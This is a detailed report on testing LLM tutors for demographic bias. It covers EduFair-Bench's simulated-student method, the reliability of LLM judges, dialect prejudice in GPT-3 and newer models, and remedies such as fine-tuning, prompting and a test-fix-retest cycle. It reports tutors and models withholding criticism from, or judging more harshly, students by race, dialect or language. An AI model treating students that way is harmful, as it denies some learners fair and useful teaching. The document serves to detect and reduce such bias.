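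The largest comparison comes from outside education. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They signalled race by a name, African American Vernacular English (AAVE), an earlier conversation or a direct statement. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little average difference between Black and White users. Dialect and direct statements often produced a difference, but not always in the same direction. In about a third of cases, a test that used only one sign would have shown a difference in the opposite direction from most of the signs. The models could answer only "yes", "no" or a number, so the effects may differ in size in a tutor's explanations.

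The researchers also asked the models to guess each user's race. GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" for 99% of users described as Black, but for only 9% to 36% of those with names common among Black people, depending on the list of names, and about 10% of those writing in AAVE. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user writing in AAVE was Black, yet its answers to AAVE and standard English differed more than the other models' did. A model can therefore treat a dialect differently without inferring race, so a tutor that ignores race may still respond badly to how a student writes.

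The effects of names probably depend more on what the model infers, so they are easy to miss. Suppose a tutor makes 0.2 fewer criticisms when it infers that a student is Black, and it makes that inference from a name one time in five. The average difference falls to 0.04 criticisms, and the effect size falls from 0.1 to 0.02. Detecting this smaller effect with the same reliability would take about 19,600 pairs instead of 785.

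## Tests with simulated tutoring conversations

Comparing single responses from a matched pair can miss a difference that appears only later in a conversation. A tutor might give two students equally good first hints, then reveal the answer to one of them as soon as she hesitates. To catch this, a tester needs someone to reply to the tutor. Recruiting real students is slow, and a test designed to find biased tutoring would expose some of them to it. Researchers therefore often use a simulated student, an LLM instructed to play the student.

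EduFair-Bench, which Zhao and colleagues released in September 2026, works this way. They believe it is the first test to measure an LLM tutor's teaching quality and fairness together.

### How EduFair-Bench works

The researchers first looked for questions that would require tutoring. They started with 35,151 maths items that came with example tutoring dialogues and kept 907 in which the student made at least two mistakes but eventually recovered, and the tutor never revealed the answer. They then added as many as 500 questions each in physics and chemistry.

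The student is always Llama 3.1 8B, which is prompted to act struggling and unmotivated, make frequent mistakes and ask for the answer. The tutor also receives one of nine facts about the student: female or male, native-born or immigrant, a first language of English or another language, or a low-income, middle-class or high-income family. In the main test the student model never receives this fact, so a label such as "immigrant" can't directly change how it writes. Each conversation lasts at most ten turns.

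Zhao and colleagues tested five tutors: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, TutorRL-7B (a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to teach), a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and GPT-5 mini. There were 1,907 questions in nine versions each, and the first four tutors each held up to 17,163 conversations, one for each version of each question. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini only 272 maths questions and 150 questions in each science.

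An LLM judge, GPT-OSS 120B, then answered five yes-or-no questions about each of the tutor's turns.

| Measure | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Finding the mistake | The tutor responds to the student's actual error |
| Giving away the answer | The tutor reveals something the student should have worked out |
| Breaking down steps | The tutor sets a specific smaller task and does not solve it in the same turn |
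| A usable next step | The turn leaves the student with real thinking to do |
| Tone | The tutor softens the correction, for example with "not quite" |

The first and last measures apply only when the student has just made a mistake. A conversation's score on each measure is the share of applicable turns that received a "yes". The researchers also counted turns, words and question marks, which doesn't require a judge.

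### How the scores become a measure of bias

Suppose a tutor breaks down the steps in 80% of its turns with a native-born student and in 40% with an immigrant student working on the same question. The difference for that question is +0.4. Zhao and colleagues rank all such differences by size, ignoring the sign. They add up the ranks of the positive differences (W+) and of the negative ones (W−), and calculate the rank-biserial correlation:

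r = (W+ − W−) / (W+ + W−)

If four questions give differences of +0.4, +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1, their ranks by absolute size are 4, 3, 2 and 1. W+ is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 and W− is 2, so r = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A value of 0 means that W+ and W− are equal, and 1 or −1 means that every difference favours the same group.

However, r does not measure how large the differences are. Differences of +0.04, +0.03, −0.02 and +0.01 also give 0.6. Questions on which both students get the same score add nothing to either sum, so if 880 of 907 questions were tied, r could still be large because of the other 27.

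The researchers treat an r of 0.10 or more in either direction as practically meaningful, a threshold they take from psychology. They mostly report averages of the absolute value of r. These averages cannot be negative, so chance alone makes them greater than zero even for a fair tutor.

Zhao and colleagues do not report how much greater, so the following calculation is not theirs. If a tutor is fair, each untied difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. With n untied pairs, r is then a sum of the ranks 1 to n with random signs, divided by the sum of the ranks, and its standard deviation is

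√(2(2n + 1) / (3n(n + 1))).

| Untied pairs | Standard deviation of r | Average r, ignoring sign | Probability of reaching 0.10 in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 54% |
| 150 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 29% |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 907 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1% |

The threshold of 0.10 is strict enough for maths if few questions are tied. In the GPT-5 mini tests in physics or chemistry, a perfectly fair tutor would reach it by chance on more than a quarter of individual results. With fewer than about 85 untied pairs, a fair tutor would average above 0.10. The researchers do not report how many pairs were tied.

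### Gaps by tutor and by identity

The next table averages the published results for each tutor across subjects, identities and teaching measures. The chance column uses the calculation above and assumes no ties.

| Tutor | Average r, ignoring sign | Expected by chance | Subject–identity averages of 0.10 or more (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.067 | 0.038 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.113 | 0.038 | 7 |
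| TutorRL-7B | 0.095 | 0.038 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.115 | 0.038 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.115 | 0.069 | 5 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that capability and fairness are largely unrelated, because Llama had the smallest gaps and the four tutors they consider more capable all had wider ones. But the difference between Llama and GPT-5 mini may come from GPT-5 mini's smaller sample, since its average gap is about 1.7 times what chance would produce and Llama's is about 1.8 times. Llama was also tutoring a copy of itself. Five models are too few to establish a link in any case, but the results give developers a reason not to assume that a stronger model is fairer.

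Averaged across all tutors and subjects, the gap is largest for first language (0.120), followed by income (0.102), immigration (0.097) and gender (0.084). Immigration is slightly below income, although the researchers report larger gaps for first language and immigration than for gender and income. Their claim about immigration is based on a few high values, mainly 0.216 for DeepSeek-R1 in physics.

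Gaps also appeared in the version that gave the tutor only a name (Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon), averaging 0.14 in physics and about 0.07 in the other two subjects. But each combination of gender and ethnicity had only one name, so a reaction to "Ji-Yoon" in particular would look the same as a reaction to Asian girls in general.

In a third version, both the tutor and the simulated student received information about the student's gender, and sometimes they received conflicting information. The gaps were larger when the information conflicted in 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the tutor's handling of gender is a major source of the gaps.

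The result fits another explanation equally well. Suppose that telling the tutor the student is female raises a teaching score by 0.15, while telling the simulated student that it is female lowers the score by 0.08. The gap between female and male is then 0.07 when the tutor and student are told the same gender, and 0.23 when they are told different ones. If the tutor caused the 0.08 effect and the student the 0.15 effect, the gaps would be the same size. Only the signs of the gaps could distinguish the two explanations, and the published averages for this test omit the signs.

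### Consistent bias or chance?

A tutor with a stable bias should treat the same group worse in different subjects. Five tutors, four kinds of identity and five measures make 100 combinations, each with a signed r for maths, physics and chemistry. All three signs agree in 24 of them, excluding one combination where a value rounds to zero. About 25 would agree if the signs were random.

For example, DeepSeek-R1's r for immigration on finding the mistake was −0.24 in maths, +0.22 in chemistry and −0.36 in physics. Zhao and colleagues do not say which group's score they subtracted from the other's, but whichever group did better in maths did worse in chemistry. A real bias could differ by subject, but it is harder to see why it would reverse between chemistry and physics when both were taught to the same grade with the same kind of question.

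However, chance may not explain everything. In maths, three of the tutors averaged between 0.09 and 0.10, about three times what chance would produce without ties. Chance could produce averages that high only if roughly nine in ten pairs were tied. That seems unlikely for a measure such as breaking down steps, which varies from turn to turn, but more plausible for tone and finding the mistake, which apply only after a mistake. Those two measures make up only two-fifths of the results but account for 36 of the 56 largest values (above about 0.17).

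Readers can't use the published 95% confidence intervals to decide which gaps are real. The researchers describe them as bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the questions and should get narrower as the number of questions grows. But each one extends on either side of r by 0.1 plus 0.4 times the size of r, up to a maximum of 0.28, whether it is based on 150 questions or 907.

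Repeating conversations under identical conditions would have directly measured how much the results vary by chance, but Zhao and colleagues held only one conversation for each question and version. They kept the randomness settings low, which helps, but one different word in the first turn can still change the rest of the conversation. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of variation in *Instability Floors* for LLMs that make medical decisions. When they reran identical cases at ordinary settings, their main model changed its decision in 8.7% of comparisons. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

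They also show that counting how often a tutor's decision changes is a poor way to find bias. Suppose a tutor gives away the answer in half of its conversations with every student. Two conversations on the same question will then differ 50% of the time, even though the tutor is fair. If it gives away the answer in 45% of conversations with one group and 55% with another, they will differ 50.5% of the time. The average signed difference is ten percentage points, which shows the bias much more clearly.

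Tonneau and colleagues did repeat their requests to GPT-5.2, five times each. The results varied 5 to 18 times less between runs than between different ways of signalling identity, so the researchers could rule out randomness as the explanation. A developer using EduFair-Bench could make a similar check by running one version twice and reporting the gap between the two runs next to the gaps between groups.

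### Does training a tutor to teach make it fairer?

TutorRL-7B and Qwen2.5-7B allow a more controlled comparison, because one is a retrained version of the other. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, describe the training. The tutor model holds several conversations with a simulated student about the same maths problem. Afterwards the student attempts the problem repeatedly, and LLM judges check that the tutor was helpful and did not give away the answer. The training makes conversations with a high reward more likely, where

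reward = share of correct attempts − λ if any judge rejects the conversation.

With λ = 0.75, a conversation after which the student gets 60% of attempts right scores 0.60 if the judges accept it and −0.15 if they don't. Without this penalty, the trained tutor gave away the answer in 89.5% of conversations. With λ = 0.75, it did so in 10.6%, compared with 29.3% before training, and the student's success rate rose by 25 percentage points instead of 11.

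This reward does not depend on who the student is, so there was no particular reason to expect the training to reduce bias. The table shows Zhao and colleagues' results averaged over the three subjects, again ignoring signs.

| Identity | Qwen2.5-7B | TutorRL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.120 | 0.093 |
| Income | 0.140 | 0.078 |
| Immigration | 0.105 | 0.056 |
| First language | 0.088 | 0.153 |
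| All four | 0.113 | 0.095 |

Three of the four gaps shrank after training, but the gap for first language grew, and this was true in every subject. The gaps in the teaching measures also moved in different directions. In physics, the gap in tone fell from 0.294 to 0.163, while the gap in finding the mistake rose from 0.150 to 0.212. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training "redistributes rather than removes bias".

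That may be too strong, since the overall average fell slightly and some of the change could be due to chance. The larger language gap isn't consistent in direction either. TutorRL's r for first language on finding the mistake was −0.25 in maths, +0.27 in chemistry and +0.40 in physics.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also trained TutorRL with Llama 3.1 8B as the student, the same model that plays the student in EduFair-Bench. Unlike the other tutors, TutorRL had therefore been trained with the simulated student used in the test. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a single student model may not reflect the variety of real learners. Repeating the test with a different student model and with a second training run would show whether the pattern in the table is stable.

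### Can a language model play a student?

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real ones, using online chats in which trained tutors helped middle school students with maths. At each point in a chat, a model wrote the student's next message, and the researchers compared it with what the student had actually written.

When the student had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with simple instructions made the same mistake about 2% of the time. Even when it received a summary of the student's behavior in that conversation, the rate was only 19%. The models that received only instructions gave too many correct answers and wrote too formally. With an example chat to imitate, GPT-4.1 averaged 11 words per message, while the real students averaged 4. Where one student answered a tutor with just "yes", GPT-5 mini wrote a punctuated sentence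 saying which option it would enter.

Some mismatch is unavoidable, because a second real student would not write the same message either. Scarlatos and colleagues note that nobody knows how high a perfect simulation would score. Training Llama 3.1 8B on real chats made its style and behaviour more realistic, but it still reproduced the student's mistake only 5–7% of the time.

In a tutoring test, how a simulated student reacts to teaching matters more than whether it sounds like a child. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) gave models a wrong answer caused by a known misconception, followed by one of three kinds of feedback. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B, the model that plays EduFair-Bench's student, switched to the right answer on arithmetic problems.

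| Feedback | Switched to the right answer |
|---|---|
| Addresses the student's misconception | 73% |
| Addresses a different misconception | 68% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 59% |

A student who really held the misconception should benefit much more from the first kind. Llama seems mostly to have responded to any correction by solving the problem again. Larger models were no better in this respect. Llama 3.3 70B switched in 91%, 89% and 73% of cases. Zhao and colleagues' instructions push the student harder towards failure, so the exact rates may not carry over.

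EduFair-Bench scores the tutor's behavior rather than the student's learning, so this weakness matters less than it would in a test of learning. But if the simulated student recovers after almost any feedback, it makes fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer turns for scoring the tutor's tone and whether it finds the mistake. It would also hide the consequences of bias, because if a tutor gave one group vague hints and another group precise ones, the simulated students in both groups would recover about equally often.

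EduFair-Bench's student writes the same fluent English whatever the tutor has been told about its first language, so the test measures only the effect of the label. A real student who is still learning English may misread a hint or ask what a word means, and the tutor has to adapt. The test can't measure how well a tutor handles such messages.

An alternative is to instruct the student model to write as an immigrant or a dialect speaker, but this may introduce a new bias. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fluent simulations can reduce varied learners to stereotypes. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated customers with real people from four countries in tests of a shopping assistant. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing the model that played the customer changed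 the assistant's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulated students could likewise be least accurate for the students a bias test is meant to protect.

Asking people whether a simulated student seems real is a weak check. In *CONVOLEARN* (Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam, 2026), 323 teachers tutored a simulated middle school student called Jamie, and 61% rated its realism 4 or 5 out of 5. But a simulated student can seem realistic in conversation and still respond to hints differently from a real one. The teachers also struggled to connect lessons to the culture of a student whose background they didn't know, so tests with a student like Jamie may be a poor measure of that part of teaching.

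### Can a language model judge the teaching?

EduFair-Bench has tens of thousands of conversations, too many to read by hand, so its results depend on the LLM judge. Zhao and colleagues compared the judge's labels with those that three researchers gave to 180 of the tutors' turns. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, measures agreement beyond chance. Alpha was 1.00 for tone, 0.94 for finding the mistake, 0.87 for giving away the answer and 0.79 for the other two measures.

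This is good agreement, but it may be somewhat inflated. The 180 turns came from only 18 conversations, and the researchers appear to have refined the scoring rules on those same conversations. Eighteen conversations are also too few to show whether the judge makes more mistakes for some groups of students than for others.

The judge's one known weakness was that it could give the tutor too much credit. In a chemistry conversation, the tutor asked why a fluid is called "supercritical" and immediately gave the reason. The judge credited the tutor with breaking down the steps and leaving a usable next step, but the human labelers credited it with neither. Zhao and colleagues argue that such errors cannot create a gap between the two groups because they affect both equally.

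That is true only if the tutor answers its own questions equally often for both groups. If it does so more often for immigrants, which would itself be a bias, the judge will overrate the tutor more in their conversations, which hides part of the gap. Random errors also shrink gaps. Suppose a tutor sets a usable next step in 60% of turns for one group and 50% for another, and the judge gets one label in ten wrong at random. The measured rates will be 58% and 50%, so a ten-point gap shrinks to eight.

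LLM judges also seem better at recognising warmth than usefulness. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), eight people with maths tutoring experience rated the same responses as an LLM. The rank correlation between the human and LLM ratings was 0.79 for how caring a response was but only 0.54 for how useful it was. If a tutor is equally kind to everyone but less useful to some, an LLM judge may miss the difference.

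Typos and informal spelling can also distort an LLM judge's verdicts. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added both to model responses and asked four LLM judges whether the responses were biased. The changes more often led judges to find bias in neutral responses than to miss bias they had previously found. EduFair-Bench's judge has a different task, and the benchmark's simulated student probably makes few typos. A developer who runs the same kind of judge on real students' chats should first check that spelling alone doesn't change the scores.

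Tutoring conversations are still hard to judge when a person plays the student instead of a simulation. For *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), Google's LearnLM team had 189 educators play students in conversations with pairs of AI models, including Google's own. The educators rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o as equally helpful for reaching the student's goal, but other experts who read the same conversations clearly preferred Gemini. The team suggests that what feels helpful to a student at the time, such as getting the answer, often differs from good teaching.

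Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed 88 studies of LLM tutoring and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, while only 10 measured what people learned. They warn that a simulated student and a judge can share blind spots, so a tutor can score well by suiting both. EduFair-Bench reduces this risk by using models from different companies for the student and the judge. But its judge and one of its tutors, GPT-5 mini, are both from OpenAI, which is another reason to be cautious when comparing that tutor with the rest. When comparing groups of students, a developer could have teachers score a random sample of paired conversations from each group, without telling them which version the tutor had received.

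## Experiments on correcting biased responses

A developer who finds that a tutor treats students unequally can change the text the model learns from, the later tuning that shapes its behaviour, or the instructions and student information it receives in the finished product. Fixing the problem at an early stage could help every tutor built on the model, but most tutoring companies adapt somebody else's model and control only the later stages.

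### Whose writing enters the training text

Developers discard much of the text they collect from the web. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a quality filter, a small model that scored web pages by how closely they resembled text the developers considered good. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from its published description, training it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. They then ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools.

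The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from urban areas with more graduates and more expensive homes. Each effect was modest, but they add up. Doubling local home values, for example, raised the average score by only one percentage point. But by the published coefficients, a school in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 would score about 13 points higher than one in an entirely rural county where 15% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. All the factors together still explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

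The filter's scores were also a poor measure of the quality of student writing. On 12,100 essays from an English test for non-native speakers, they barely correlated with the graders' marks (r = 0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. Essays about advertising scored high, while essays about travelling in a group, a topic that invited personal experiences, scored low.

A different filter could keep more writing from under-represented students. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American Language, another name for AAVE, makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training sets. But Gururangan and colleagues measured which articles the filter preferred and did not train a model on the filtered articles, so their study can't show how much a better filter would change a tutor's comments.

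### Does a cleaned-up model stay clean?

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether removing stereotypes from a pretrained model still helps after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. Before fine-tuning, they applied an algorithm that estimates which part of the model's internal numbers represents gender and subtracts it.

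The cleaning weakened the pretrained model's associations between pronouns and occupations, but it made almost no difference to the fine-tuned model. Regardless of the amount of cleaning, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Even a model with no pretraining had a similar pattern of errors.

The fine-tuning data explained most of this pattern. The model did relatively better on women's biographies in occupations where more of the biographies were about women. But when the researchers balanced the two pronouns within each occupation, the pretrained model's biases hardly changed, probably because balancing changes the number of each kind of biography but not their wording. By the same reasoning, a developer who fine-tunes a tutor on equal numbers of comments to Black and White students will gain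 little if teachers wrote softer comments to the Black students.

Reducing bias at an earlier stage of training can help. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) fine-tuned models to reduce bias, then fine-tuned them again for a new task, and some of the reduction remained.

Both studies used models that learned a narrow task from labelled examples. Many tutors instead rely on written instructions, which don't change the model's internal numbers. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested this case by having Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models decide which of two workers a pronoun referred to. Across 40 occupations, the models' gender biases before and after receiving task instructions correlated at 0.94 or higher.

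A high correlation means the pattern of bias persisted, but it doesn't measure the size of the bias. If instructions halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. When Llama 3 70B received ordinary instructions for the task, its average bias fell by more than half, from 22% to 10%. A tutoring company should therefore expect its tutor to inherit the model's stereotypes, but it has to test the finished tutor to find out how strong they are.

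### Swapping identities in the training text

Researchers can also change what the training text says about each group. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023) includes one such method, counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of the text with identity words swapped. If every story about a struggling Maria is repeated with the name Sarah, and every story about a successful Sarah with the name Maria, the names no longer predict who struggles. This addresses historical bias directly, unlike collecting more of the same text.

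The swaps can also introduce errors. "In 1900, most American women could not vote" becomes false if a program replaces "women" with "men". Dialect is even harder to swap, because a program can't turn standard English into convincing AAVE by replacing words from a list.

### Human feedback and dialect

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) examined whether tuning on human feedback removes racial bias. They compared GPT-3, which was not tuned this way, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. In one test, they named African Americans openly and recorded the adjectives that each model associated with them most strongly. In the other, they gave each model tweets in African American Vernacular English or standard English, without mentioning race, and measured how it would complete a sentence that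 began with "A person who says" and the tweet.

The table shows the average favourability of the five strongest adjectives, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Race named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| AAVE text, race not named | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The journal version, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, prints the first figure without its minus sign, but the reported test statistic fits a negative value better.

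Open attitudes improved by 1.27 points, while attitudes to AAVE barely changed. Each average comes from only nine measurements, so attitudes to AAVE may have improved by up to about 0.55 points, which is still less than half the improvement in open attitudes. The two models may also differ in more than human feedback. Larger models in the study were better at processing AAVE than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers, and every model assigned those speakers lower IQs.

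One explanation is that people who rate responses can recognise an openly racist statement but cannot tell from a single response that a standard-English speaker would have received a better one. The journal version adds that common human-feedback datasets lack examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. Tuning may even favour standard English. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research finding that reward models, which stand in for human raters during tuning, often score standard English higher than AAVE.

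Even the improvement in openly stated attitudes may have a drawback in a tutor. GPT-3.5's strongest associations with African Americans included "brilliant" and "passionate", which resemble the generous praise that models gave when Tan and colleagues described a student as Black. Neither study shows that human feedback caused the praise. But a developer who checks only whether a model speaks well of every group could judge a tutor fair when it is withholding criticism from some students.

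### Dialect bias in newer models

The models in that study date from 2023 or earlier. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) ran a similar test on ten open-weight models, asking about tenants, neighbours and roommates. On average, the models were about 17% more likely to choose a negative adjective after a sentence in AAVE than after its standard equivalent.

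The effect was small (d = 0.18), and the differences were only modestly larger than those produced by a trivial change, such as saying that a person likes red rather than blue. Some opposite adjectives also both became more likely for AAVE speakers, such as "dirty" and "clean" for roommates, which is hard to explain as a stereotype. The newer models seem to react to dialect, but these results are much weaker evidence of prejudice than the earlier ones. The two studies used different adjectives and scoring methods, so their results can't be compared to determine whether the bias has shrunk.

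In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had three models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally rated AAVE tweets less favourably than standard versions with the same meaning. The gap was usually larger when a model rated both versions together, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect size rose by 52%. An AI tutor that comments fairly on individual essays could therefore be less fair when a teacher asks it to rank the class.

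The researchers then tried to correct Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning it to give each AAVE tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the effect sizes shrank for about half the traits and grew for others. When it rated the two versions side by side, they shrank for only four of the 12 traits and grew for the other eight, so the training apparently did not carry over well to this slightly different task.

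A developer could adapt this method to a writing tutor by training it to give the same comments on two versions of an essay, but would have to decide which comments are right. Kondapally and colleagues used the scores for standard English because those were less negative. Comments to White students are not necessarily a good model for a tutor, since Tan and colleagues found that these comments more often discouraged writing in the first person, which may be poor advice for a letter about one's own experience. Having teachers choose the better comment in each pair would be safer. The developer should also check that the model still distinguishes strong work from weak, because a model that gives every student identical comments would also meet the training goal.

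### Telling the model to be fair

Instructions are the cheapest remedy, and any company can try them. Sivakumar and colleagues compared several instructions on Llama 3 8B. In the table, bias is the average difference between how often the model picked an occupation for "he" and for "she". The accuracy columns cover sentences with only one correct answer, where that answer either fitted a gender stereotype or went against it.

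| Instruction | Bias | Accuracy, fits stereotype | Accuracy, against stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| Avoid bias | 25.8% | 98.5% | 89.8% |
| Reconsider the answer to remove bias | 29.6% | 98.3% | 88.8% |
| Reason with neutral placeholders first | 5.7% | 91.4% | 89.3% |
| "Most" workers defy the stereotype | 9.3% | 95.4% | 96.6% |

Asking the model to avoid bias made little difference, and asking it to reconsider made the bias slightly worse. The placeholder method replaced gendered words with neutral ones before showing the model the original sentence. It removed most of the bias and narrowed the accuracy gap from 6.9 points to 2.1. But accuracy fell for both kinds of sentence, which the gaps alone would not show.

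The last method told the model, for instance, that most drummers are women. It kept accuracy high, but the remaining biases tended to reverse the original ones. A tutor told that most girls excel at maths might likewise start to expect less of boys. How well the remedies worked also depended on the model. In Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B, the placeholder method barely changed the original pattern of bias.

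Kondapally and colleagues found that an instruction to rate both dialects fairly sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run. Jadhav and colleagues told models to ignore informal language when grading essays, but the models still marked essays down for it.

### Leaving identity out, and what students may lose

Deleting the student's race from the prompt seems to prevent much of the problem, and a tutor does not need to know it to comment on an essay. When Tan and colleagues gave the models only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, some of the same language appeared as when race was stated, but the effects were smaller and less consistent. A company could also remove the student's name before sending the essay to the model and put it back in the reply, though the student's dialect would remain in the essay.

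Language and disability status are different because they can indicate that a student needs help. When the prompt mentioned a learning disability, the models used words like "shorter" and "break down" more often, and "reasoning" and "analysis" less often. A student with dyslexia might benefit from shorter comments and one correction at a time. If the developer hides the disability from the model, the student avoids lowered expectations but also loses that support. Tan and colleagues suggest that adapting to students' needs may be better than "blindness" to them, as long as the developer makes the approach explicit.

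One way to do this is to replace the label with a specific instruction:

| In the student's profile | What the tutor receives |
|---|---|
| Race | Nothing |
| Dyslexia | "Use short sentences and explain one correction at a time. Hold the argument to the usual standard." |
| English learner | "Explain academic words such as 'counterargument' with an example. Comment on ideas before grammar." |

The student or a teacher should choose the instruction, because two students with the same label may need different help. Even then, the model might guess the disability from the request for short sentences and soften its criticism anyway. None of the experiments described here tested this remedy. A direct test would compare feedback on the same essays with the label, with the instruction and with neither. Teachers would judge whether each version gave the student the support she needed and still criticised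 her argument.

### Checking responses with a second model

A company can also have a second model review each response before the student sees it. The reviewer could catch an obvious stereotype, such as suggesting that a Hispanic student write about family responsibilities. Withheld criticism would be harder to catch, because a gentle comment may look reasonable on its own.

The reviewer needs a comparison to find missing criticism, so the tutor could write one set of comments with the student's profile and another without it. The reviewer could then flag any important criticism that appears only in the second set. This roughly doubles the computing needed for each response. The reviewer will also make mistakes, since LLM judges can mistake typos for signs of bias and are better at recognising warmth than usefulness. People should therefore check a sample of the responses it approves as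 well as those it flags.

### A test, fix and retest cycle for a writing tutor

Suppose a company suspects that its tutor gives less criticism to students whose profiles suggest they are Black. Before testing, the company should decide what to measure and how much difference it will accept. It might count useful criticisms of the argument and evidence, and allow an average difference of at most 0.2 criticisms per essay. Teachers who can't see the students' profiles would count the criticisms or check a model's counts.

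The company then divides its essays into two sets, one for finding the problem and trying out remedies, and one for the final test. The test essays should come from different assignments than the first set, because Tan and colleagues found that the typical words for race and gender changed considerably between two essay topics. They should also have names that the company didn't use during development.

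On the first set, the company compares responses to matched pairs and submits some identical prompts twice to measure random variation. If it finds a gap, it tries one change at a time so it can tell which one worked, starting with the simplest, such as deleting a profile field.

However, if the test pairs differed only in the race field, deleting that field makes the two copies in each pair identical, and the tutor will pass no matter how it reacts to names or dialect. The retest has to vary something the model still receives.

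The company runs the chosen version on the held-out pairs once. A result of "no significant difference" is not enough to pass, since a small test will rarely find one. Instead, the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap should lie between −0.2 and 0.2. If the differences between paired responses have a standard deviation of 2, and the true gap is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires about

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × 2 / 0.2)² ≈ 857 pairs.

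The company also has to check that the teaching hasn't got worse. The next table gives invented figures for the average number of useful criticisms per essay under two remedies.

| Version | Names common among Black students | Names common among White students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tutor | 3.60 | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| Remedy A | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Remedy B | 3.95 | 4.00 | 0.05 |

Remedy A closes the gap completely by giving everyone less useful feedback. Remedy B is better, and with 857 pairs its interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.16, so it passes. Counting criticisms won't reveal every loss of quality, so teachers should also compare old and new comments on the same essays without knowing which is which. The company should repeat the comparison for other groups, because a change can narrow some gaps and widen others, as the retraining of TutorRL-7B did.

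When a student has a label such as dyslexia, the test should allow for helpful differences in the tutor's responses. The company can list in advance what may change, such as sentence length and the number of corrections at a time, and what must stay the same, such as whether the tutor points out missing evidence. The tutor passes if it makes the useful changes and holds the student's argument to the same standard.

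If the chosen version fails, the company can study the failures, but it then needs new held-out essays for the next attempt. Otherwise it will gradually fit the tutor to the test. It should also repeat the cycle whenever it changes the underlying model.

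## How products have been tested, and what rules require

Companies rarely publish bias tests of their own tutors. The few public tests of real products vary in size and in how closely they resemble tutoring.

### A maths assessment checked before launch

UPchieve is a US non-profit whose volunteers tutor students from low-income families online. In 2024 it wanted an LLM to read the transcript of a tutoring session and estimate how well the student knew the maths. Before building the feature, it tested GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus for racial bias.

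The first test was a general one in which the models completed prompts about African Americans and European Americans, and a program rated how favourable the completions were. Positive ratings were 5.4% higher for African Americans and negative ratings were 4.8% lower. UPchieve suspected that the developers had trained their models on this well-known test or tuned them to do well on it. The test is also a poor guide to how a model marks students' work, because it measures only how the model writes about groups.

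The second test was much closer to the product. UPchieve had the race and standardised maths scores of 100 students from an earlier trial. It selected 66 sessions that took place within a week of a maths test and contained enough conversation to judge. The models estimated each student's score on the test's scale of 0 to 1,400. The researchers then compared the average error across racial groups to see whether the models were less accurate for some groups, treating the standardised test score as correct.

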